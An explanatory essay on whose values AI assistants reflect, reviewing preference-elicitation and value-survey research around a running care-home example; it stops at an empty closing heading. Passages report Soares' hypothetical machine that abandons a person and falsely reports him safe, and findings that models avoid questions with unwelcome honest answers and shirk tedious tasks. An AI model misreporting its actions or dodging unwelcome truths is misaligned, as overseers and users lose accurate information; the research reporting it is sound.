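# Whose values an AI assistant reflects: common defaults and the values of particular people and communities

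## What it means to hold, know or serve someone's values

An AI assistant is a language model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, that a company has trained to answer questions and carry out tasks for users. People disagree deeply about family, religion, money and death, and they often ask assistants about these subjects without saying anything about themselves. The assistant then gives its default answer, the one it produces when nothing in the conversation indicates whose values apply. A value here is a lasting standard by which someone judges what is good, right or important. Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how AI systems could serve people whose values differ, and the default is one of their main concerns.

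Suppose a woman's father can no longer wash or dress himself and has begun to fall at night. She asks an assistant whether to move him into a care home. The assistant tells her to look after her own health, warns her about burnout, suggests that she ask her father how much independence he wants to keep, and lists questions to ask the staff on a visit. In her community, people believe that grown children have a duty to care for their parents at home, and that relatives should come and help a daughter who is exhausted. The reply is accurate and polite, but it treats the move as an open question when her community considers it settled. It also bases the decision on her wellbeing and his independence, which her community would not put first.

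### Holding, knowing and serving

Someone who complains that an assistant "has the wrong values" could mean several things. An assistant *holds* a value if that value guides its conduct, whoever is asking. It *knows* that person's values if it can predict them, including what she would say about a case she has not mentioned. It *serves* her values if it acts on them for her. Even if she shares her community's sense of duty, an assistant can hold, know or serve that value without doing the other two.

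The most familiar case is probably an assistant that knows a person's values but doesn't serve them. Asked what families in her community expect of a daughter, the assistant may describe the duty accurately, down to which relatives would object to a move. Asked her original question in a fresh conversation, it goes back to burnout and independence. Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that even a far more powerful machine, intelligent enough to understand what people intend, will not pursue it unless someone builds it to do so. He compared this to the way people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, yet see nothing abhorrent in contraceptives.

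An assistant can serve someone's values without sharing them, just as a lawyer can serve a client whose way of life she would never choose. Suppose a woman writes that her father is staying at home, and asks for a rota of night shifts for three siblings and a letter to her employer about shorter hours. An assistant that favours care homes by default can still do both tasks well. It can also do them without knowing much about her beyond what she has decided, and may have no idea what she would think of a paid night nurse or a feeding tube.

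Suppose a developer had trained an assistant to treat care at home as a binding duty in everything it does. The assistant would hold her value without knowing that she shares it, since it would give the same advice to a user who found the idea oppressive. It could also serve her badly. If she said that her father was no longer safe in the house, it might keep recommending home care, whereas she would reconsider because she accepts the duty for his sake.

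Developers differ on how far an assistant should hold values of its own and how far it should serve other people's. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its assistant, Askell and Carlsmith ask for both. They want Claude to have good values and be good at its job, as a person can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) emphasizes serving. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should follow instructions in a set order of authority rather than pursue that goal autonomously. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would have to adjudicate morality "at a very broad level". The two approaches still overlap. OpenAI also sets hard rules that no user can override, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and, by default, to keep its opinions on contested political topics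 to itself.

Some philosophers would object to saying that an assistant "holds" values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only objectives that people have programmed. Even on that view, an assistant can behave consistently, and we can ask whose values its behavior resembles.

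### Four things that "normal" can mean

A defender of the reply about the care home might call it the normal answer. The word runs together four separate facts.

What most people do is a statistical norm, and counting how many families with a father this frail move him into a care home would establish it. What most people approve of is a matter of opinion, and it can conflict with what they do. Where places are scarce and expensive, most families may keep a parent at home even though most of the same people think a care home would be better. What her community approves of is a moral norm, and it can remain in force even if many members fall short of it. A neighbour who has quietly moved his own mother into a care home may still think it shameful. The woman's own values are a separate matter. She may accept the duty exactly as her aunts describe it, or she may think that a good care home ten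 minutes away, with a visit every evening, fulfils it.

An assistant can go wrong by presenting majority opinion as a user's own, or by guessing her community from her surname and repeating that community's norm to her.

None of the four settles what she ought to do, either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases this point on the philosophical distinction between facts and values. He argues that people can be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe, so an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from their choices. He extends this to communities, arguing that wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice acceptable. A norm of home care could be oppressive if all the work fell to one daughter.

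### Values and preferences

A preference is a choice of one option over another. The woman picks the shorter of two replies; after three nights without sleep she clicks on a brochure for a home. Both are preferences, and neither shows what she thinks is right. Gabriel separated six things that an AI system might follow, and they come apart in her case:

- Instructions: she asked for care homes within ten miles, so the assistant lists them.
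- Expressed intentions: it recognises that she wants help with a decision, which a list does not give her.
- Revealed preferences: it notices that she reads every page on home nursing and closes the ones on care homes, and goes by that.
- Informed preferences: it works from what she would want if she reasoned well and knew the costs and her father's prognosis.
- Interests: it promotes what is objectively good for her, including sleep.
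- Values: it does what is morally right, as an individual or a society defines it.

The common reply comes closest to following the woman's interests, but her community's complaint is about values. Gabriel's last item, values, refers to the "individual or society", which leaves open whether the assistant should follow her values or her community's.

He distrusted revealed preferences for several reasons. People choose things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live. They also adapt to deprivation, so a daughter whom nobody has ever helped may not think to ask for help. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) adds the long-studied gap between attitudes and behaviour. Someone may act against a value because circumstances constrain her, or because she is trading it against another. Li also draws on philosophers' distinction between thin concepts, such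 as "good" and "bad", and thick ones, such as "cruel", which describe an act and judge it at once. "Abandoning him" is thick in this sense, while a click on the better of two answers expresses only a very thin judgement.

Alignment research has nevertheless worked mostly with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, audited 94 papers on value alignment. They collected 576 papers that cited four influential ones between 2016 and 2024, ranked them by citations and kept those in which values were a central concern. Of the papers audited, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow.

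Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Much of the agreement on definitions could be chance, because most papers fell on the same side of that question. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22 there, where 1 is perfect agreement. The way the sample was built also tilts it towards preferences, because three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The sampling is less likely to explain why so many papers on value alignment never say what a value is. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, similarly opens by saying that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

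### How developers make an assistant

The reliance on preferences comes partly from the way developers build these systems. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage will continue. The pretrained model is not yet an assistant, and it might follow the woman's question with a second question or an imitation of a quarrel on a carers' forum. Its training text contains many attitudes to ageing parents, and it has no settled way of choosing among them.

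Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one. Smart and colleagues found that in a growing number of projects the rater is another language model. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the assistant directly on the raters' choices.

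A paired rating holds very little information. If a rater prefers the reply about burnout to one that begins from duty, the data record which reply the rater chose, but usually not why, or whether the rater has ever cared for a parent. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They acknowledged, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values in any broader sense.

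Companies also write rules. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to generate artificial examples and to rank responses. OpenAI trains its models towards its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave, and describes the defaults in it as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the business deploying the model has stated a preference. The duty to care for a father at home can therefore enter an answer through the pretraining text, the people who write examples, the raters, the rules, or the woman's own message. If she does not mention the duty, whether the answer reflects it depends on what the developer did earlier.

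### Where the question came from

Researchers were asking how a machine could learn what people want well before chatbots existed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of starting with optimal behaviour and finding the reward function it optimises. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour, because all behaviour then scores the same. They used a heuristic to choose the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from inferior alternatives. This makes the calculation tractable, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function is the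 one the person really has. An observer who sees a daughter visit her father every evening cannot tell from the visits alone whether she acts from love, duty, fear of gossip or hope of an inheritance.

Soares considered the problem for superintelligent machines and identified another risk in relying on what people observe. Suppose a machine must hide its operator's friend. It could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. The operator, seeing only the report and the improvements, might prefer this to the machine actually keeping the friend safe. Soares also wanted machines to detect where their training examples give little guidance and ask about it, as an assistant might ask the woman what her family expects before advising her. A related idea appears in research on assistance games, in which the machine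 learns a person's aims while cooperating with that person.

Most of this work considered one person or one group of operators. Soares raised conflicts between people only in his closing discussion, as philosophical problems that were hard to approach at the time. Gabriel made them his main subject. He argued that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason would not persuade everyone to accept it, and building it into powerful technology would impose it on the rest. He therefore asked how to choose principles that people could accept as fair even while they continued to disagree. He considered human rights, principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position, and ways of combining people's views, such as voting.

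### Whom an assistant serves

Others besides the woman may have a claim on the assistant. She may have reached it through a hospital's discharge service or a care-home company's website, and the hospital or company will have given it instructions of its own. Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Anthropic's models), and users. Third parties are not principals, although Claude should weigh their interests. LaCroix also counts people whom a system affects as principals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise includes society's needs as well as the user's in its test of a good system.

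How we judge the care-home reply depends on which people we consider. Under Askell and Carlsmith's scheme, the father's interests count, but his daughter gives the instructions. Under LaCroix's, an assistant could satisfy both the daughter and the business and still be misaligned with the father, who hasn't written to it and may want to go.

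## The view that assistants have values of their own

Suppose a hospital social worker, a son in another city and a stranger on another continent each ask the assistant about moving a frail father, and all three replies discuss the carer's health and the father's independence. Assuming that the assistant values those two things would be a good way to predict its fourth reply. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, the assistant has those values if assuming so successfully predicts its replies in this way.

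*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher most closely associated with this approach, used the example of chess computers. A player facing one predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to win, without looking at its code. A value is more than a desire because it is a standard to judge by, but an interpretationist can treat it in the same way. On this view, an assistant values independence if supposing that it does predicts what it recommends, what it warns about and which plans it questions.

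Interpretationism requires little else. Lederman and Mahowald stress that even very simple creatures could have attitudes on this view, which does not presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence. An assistant could therefore value a father's independence without feeling anything when he loses it. The theory leaves open whether the assistant feels anything.

Sceptics often reply that a language model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. It also ignores post-training. They also warn against trusting good performance too quickly, since performance can collapse after trivial changes to a task. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply a similar standard to beliefs and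 desires, asking whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive, but judged the evidence inconclusive.

### Choices on a single scale

In the best-known attempt to find such stability, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

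They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale. Their model gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have equal averages, the formula gives 50%. If their averages differ by 1 and their variances add up to 1, it gives about 84%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best match the observed choices. If no scale fits well, the choices do not form a consistent ranking.

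The fit improved with the models' general ability. More capable models were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triplets, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. These models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

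No user appears in these prompts, so the models could not have copied a user's values. The models also produced some rankings that few users would endorse. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country equalled one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. They add that a direct question may elicit a denial of any such preference. The ratio is less secure than the low rate of cycles, because it depends on the shape of the fitted curves. Later, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputed whether the coherence extends to new cases, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) disputed whether it holds when the deployment setting changes.

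The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation where Mazeika works, now publishes comparisons of this kind for a general audience. Its *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) shows which people, companies and countries AI systems favour, and also which sports and Pokémon. A ranking requires little, and most people would hesitate to call a model's ranking of Pokémon a value even if it were perfectly consistent.

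### From a disposition to a value

A stable ranking is a disposition, but some dispositions are not values. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and let them choose which to answer. Six of the models favoured either the first or the second option so strongly that position alone would decide about three in four choices between equally attractive questions. This habit is stable and predicts behaviour, but it is not a standard for judging anything, so it is not a value.

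Wang and colleagues wanted the models' choices to have consequences, so each model had to start on whatever it picked. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version of it twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among tasks with the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 models avoided requests for ethical judgements, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. They would choose an otherwise similar question over one with an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time.

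These results bear on LaCroix's claim that an artificial agent has only the objectives people programmed. An aversion to tedium helps neither the users who want to hand over dull work nor the companies that charge for doing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have "private" preferences, much as individual people do. They could not trace the source of these preferences because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training. It may also be a mistake to decide whose values these are by where they came from. People get many of their values from parents and teachers, and we still call those values theirs.

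A preference for metaphors over word-sorting is not yet a value. A value should guide conduct beyond the choice that revealed it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted preferences do this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the pairwise method on seven models, with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality, and enacting particular policies. The fitted scales predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model ranked that outcome high in half the prompts and low in the rest. A panel of other language models compared the results without seeing the promises.

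Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, and neither did raising the stakes to 1,000 human lives. The judges could detect better work, since entries from models that were simply urged to do well won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking should not count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate it.

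This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a value directly from a fitted scale, but less so for interpretationism, because the same experiment found a case where consequences mattered. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor. Attributing an aversion to harm to these models helps predict how they work, while attributing a preference among nationalities does not, so interpretationism gives more reason to say they have the aversion than the preference. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the aversion seems to come from post-training.

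A value can also guide conduct without making a model try harder. The care-home default affects what the assistant recommends, which Zhou and Ackerman did not measure. They do cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Survey answers from 106 models

Experiments on choices can show that a model has a consistent ranking, but not how far it is from people's rankings. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, social and political attitudes. They posed each question against 625 backgrounds that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries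 per model. The human comparison group was about 95,000 people who answered the survey between 2017 and 2022.

To put models and people in the same space, they used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten types, including tradition, security, benevolence and self-direction. They marked each survey question as counting for a type, against it or neither, and added up the answers. This gives each respondent a position on ten dimensions. Each model has a set of positions, one for each background, and each country has a set made up of its respondents' positions.

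Their distance between two clouds, the 2-Wasserstein distance, combines a difference in average with a difference in spread. With a single dimension, the formula would be

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose a model averages 0.8 on self-direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so the distance is about 0.45. The difference in averages accounts for 80% of the squared distance. With ten dimensions, the second term also depends on how the values vary together.

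Most of the models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other, a distance of at most 0.484. The shift in the models' average accounted for about 91.9% of the squared gap. The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of the 21 representative models had a smaller variance than any national group. Zhang and colleagues infer that training has concentrated human values into a narrow, idealised core that belongs to the models and reflects no human population.

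The result supports the claim that models do not simply reproduce the people who use them, but "further than any country" sounds more dramatic than it is. Countries are averages over thousands of people, and averages tend to lie close together. Individuals differ much more. In the study, the average distance between people is 0.527, which is greater than the largest distance between countries. About a tenth of the respondents belong to a cluster, high in stimulation, power and self-direction, whose centre is 0.691 from the global average, further than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608.

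A country's spread of answers reflects disagreement among its people, while a model's spread reflects one system answering against many backgrounds. One person who answered the survey 625 times would probably produce a narrow spread too. On this reading, the model's narrow spread supports the view that assistants have values of their own, since we would expect it from a single holder of values and not from a sample of the public.

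The study also mixes old and new systems, from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the Claude 4.6 models, so a pattern across them might tell us little about the assistants people now use. Zhang and colleagues can reply that answers within the GPT family grew more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5, so including older models weakens the overall pattern rather than producing it. But the two Claude 4.6 models, the newest in their published table, are exceptions. They score 0.453 and 0.480 on the table's measure of spread, while no other model exceeds 0.221. More of the evidence for a stable centre in newer models comes from Wang and colleagues, whose 20 models included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that cycles in the choice of questions became rarer as capability rose. For the choice of professional tasks, that trend was no longer statistically significant once they removed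 the models whose choices depended heavily on position.

It is also unclear what the survey answers mean. A person who tells an interviewer that family is very important draws on what she has done for her own family, but a model has no family or neighbours. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) doubt that we can learn anything meaningful about a model's behaviour from its score for "valuing hedonism", and Zhang and colleagues accept that scales designed for people may miss features of models. An interpretationist can answer that the questions need not mean the same to a model as long as its answers predict something else it does. For example, a high score for self-direction might predict that an assistant will tell a daughter to ask what her father wants. This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence of how models behave, and the comparison with human respondents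 uses only questionnaire answers.

### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied conduct instead. They began with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on fact. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations and label the values in them. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply, whether Claude stated it or only acted on it. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time. The researchers point out that a Claude model may still be inclined to see helpfulness in another Claude model's replies.

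The researchers found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These also varied least between tasks. Other values were tied to particular subjects: "historical accuracy" appeared in discussions of controversial events, and "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" in relationship advice. This variation doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks values. Autonomy, for example, appeared as "patient autonomy" in health care and "learner autonomy" in education, but a person who cared about autonomy would also apply it differently in those settings.

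The count doesn't separate the values Claude holds from those it helps users act on. Huang and colleagues told the labelling model to include cases where Claude endorses a user's values and helps the user act on them. If Claude drew up the woman's rota of night shifts, the model could list "family duty" as one of Claude's values, although Claude might recommend a care home to the next person who asked. Cases where Claude and the user differ are better evidence of Claude's own values.

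| How Claude responded to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those where it responded to a value |
|---|---|---|
| Supported them, strongly or mildly | 42.7% | 66% |
| Acknowledged them neutrally | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframed them | 6.6% | 10% |
| Resisted them, strongly or mildly | 5.4% | 8% |

Claude usually supported users without imitating their values. When it supported a user who had expressed a value, the same label appeared on both sides in only 20.1% of cases, although differently worded labels can describe much the same value. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0% of all the conversations, mostly when users who seemed to value "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism" asked for harmful or unethical content. In these cases Claude clearly was not reflecting the user, but it was doing what Anthropic's usage policy requires, and few people would want it to do otherwise.

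Reframing is more informative about ordinary moral disagreement. In these replies, Claude acknowledged a user's concern and then steered them towards another way of seeing it. This was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and personal relationships. For example, if a daughter wrote that she was failing in her duty to her father, Claude would be unlikely to tell her that the duty is mistaken, but it might well respond to her guilt with reassurance and talk about her own needs.

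## The view that measured values depend on how the model is asked

The social worker, the son and the stranger who received similar advice about a frail father had all asked for help in a chat window. Suppose the assistant faced the same choice while drafting a Reddit post, writing a school essay on filial duty, or answering a quiz with two options, and favoured something different each time. A sceptic would say that none of these answers expresses the assistant's values.

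The sceptic argues that a lasting standard should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options on a form. On this view, a measured value that changes with the form is a product of the form. Models also don't reliably give the answers of people in a particular country when told to answer as those people would. The sceptic concludes that an assistant holds neither its own values nor anyone else's.

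This view has two versions. On the artefact account, the question format produces the answers, which reflect no underlying standard. On the role-playing account, the context leads the model to play a character whose answers may be fairly consistent, but another context would lead it to play a character with other values.

### Changing the format

Much of the support for this view comes from *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper tested three assumptions behind using surveys to measure a model's cultural values: that its answers stay stable when only the presentation of the questions changes, that agreement with a culture on a few topics extends to other topics, and that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture would. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

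To test stability, researchers took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its full wording. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). The models also judged 600 pairs of cover letters, each pair written to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

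The format of a question affects people's answers too. Khan and colleagues chose several of their format changes because earlier research had found that similar ones affect human judgements. They did not test people on the same changes, though, and differences between countries don't show how much one person's answers would vary with format. Their results are a good reason to distrust any survey of a model that uses a single format, but they don't show whether models are less consistent than people.

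The assumption that a country's values on a few cultural dimensions predict its values on the rest failed for both models and people. The models answered a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, whether the answers came from models or real people. Knowing only that a community honours family duty, for example, would not be enough to predict its attitude to risk.

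The most striking failure was in steering. When prompted to answer as people from a given country, the models gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from each other. Optimising the prompt with example answers cut the ratio to 1.94. The comparison is harsh because the human answers are national averages, as in the study of 106 models. Even so, a model that could reliably take on a country's outlook should have come closer.

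### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and again on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

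On the artefact account, the forced choice created the hierarchy. But answering "no preference" every time is very consistent, as we would expect from a system that valued lives equally or had learned to say so. A forced choice can also reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides. The scale with a neutral option may therefore measure what the model endorses, and the forced-choice scale may measure what it picks when it has to choose.

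*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. Stated preferences are how a model ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. Revealed preferences are the values its choices favour in 3,000 dilemmas. The study then varied whether the model could answer "equal" or "it depends".

| Where the model could give a neutral answer | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings |
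|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models |
| Abstract questions only | Higher; for Llama-3.1-405B the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The improvement in the second row suggests that many forced answers to abstract questions express no real priority. When models could answer neutrally, they did so on between 48% and 100% of those questions. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models tended to show closer agreement in this setup, so newer models may have firmer priorities.

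The collapse in the third row is weaker evidence for the sceptic than it appears. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the ranking for a model that usually abstained was based on few choices. "It depends" can also be a considered answer. For example, a daughter who cares about both her father's safety and his independence may be unable to rank them in general but still know what to do in a particular situation.

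### Short answers and long ones

Models give most advice in paragraphs, so a ranking of their values based on one-word answers is useful only if it also holds for longer answers. Nair and Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* with 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, a model picked an action, and they inferred from its choices how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and they treated values that appeared earlier as stronger preferences.

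The short and long answers correlated only weakly. Long answers of different lengths also generally correlated weakly, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with lists of 5. Post-training modestly improved consistency.

The five models came from older generations such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2 and had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, so the results may not apply well to the much larger assistants that people use now. The order of arguments is also an indirect measure, since a writer may open with the most obvious point rather than the one that matters most to her. Nair and Wang found more consistency on everyday dilemmas than on contentious public issues, which is mildly reassuring for questions like the one about the care home.

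Noise in either measure would lower the correlation even if the same values lay behind both, and averaging can reduce noise a great deal. If any two questions about a value correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k questions is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, a single answer is nearly useless, but the average of 100 answers has a reliability of about 0.92. A survey such as the one of 106 models can therefore find a stable average even if individual answers vary. But averaging reduces only errors that vary from question to question. If a model favors whichever option comes first, and "family duty" always comes first, the average will overstate the model's preference for family duty even over a thousand questions.

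### More of a good thing

*Incoherent Values?*, from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, looks for a different fault, cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A good. She should then prefer A+ to B. If she prefers A+ to A and A to B, but also prefers B to A+, her preferences form a cycle.

The researchers took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Models compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. One alternative was saving an alligator from death. With each step up the ladder, GLM-4.5 should have chosen the person's happiness over the alligator at least as often as before. According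 to the lab's summary, it did so less often at two of the six steps, including the step to the greatest happiness.

When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared versions with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the series rose or stayed level throughout. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, but models often did better when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 improved from 41.3% to 58.6% with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%.

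This test counts a fall from 19 choices in 20 to 18 as a failure, although the model still prefers both versions to the alligator and its preferences form no cycle. Yet a model that saved the alligator every time would pass. The models' choices did vary with a version's place on its ladder. A simple formula that used this place and the identity of the alternative could tell a trial in which the model chose that version from one in which it did not about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the places. The choices were therefore more orderly than the artefact account leads us to expect, but less orderly than a single consistent ranking requires.

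Series about religion and personal freedom were among the least orderly. That would matter for communities that disagree on those subjects, but the test had only one series on religion and three on personal freedom.

### A character for each context

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set out the role-playing account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who has no script and develops a character as the scene goes on. More strictly, they say the chatbot maintains a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than playing a single character. This range changes as the conversation continues, so a message full of guilt about a father and one that sets out the costs of care might bring out different advisers.

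If this view is right, the setting should matter more than the wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested this by having five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models ranked countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

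In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least, so more capable models are not always more consistent across settings. The bare question that earlier studies used gave results among the furthest from those of the other settings, so it was not a neutral baseline.

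The overall ranking of outcomes was still similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Some of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, since a model will rank curing Alzheimer's disease above owing money in almost any setting. But among outcomes about human lives, the correlation between two settings fell as low as 0.42 for one model.

The incentive test by Zhou and Ackerman also fits the role-playing account, because a hint about which character to play affected the models' writing more than the prospect of a preferred outcome did. Models wrote no better when success would bring about an outcome they ranked highly, and larger gaps between the outcomes made no difference. But calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" at the end of the prompt improved its writing, which won 61.2% of comparisons. The seven models did not include the most advanced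 ones of the time, so stronger models could respond differently.

A defender of assistants' values can accept that models play characters and point out that post-training makes one of them the default. That character answers the woman who says nothing about herself, and it may have values even if the underlying model could play someone else. Results from the MINT lab give this some support. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining passed the ladder test in 10.1% of series, while the post-trained version passed in 79.5% with reasoning off. The method may explain part of the gap, because the researchers read the pretrained version's choices directly from its probabilities, where even a tiny dip would count as a fall.

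### An unstable value or no value

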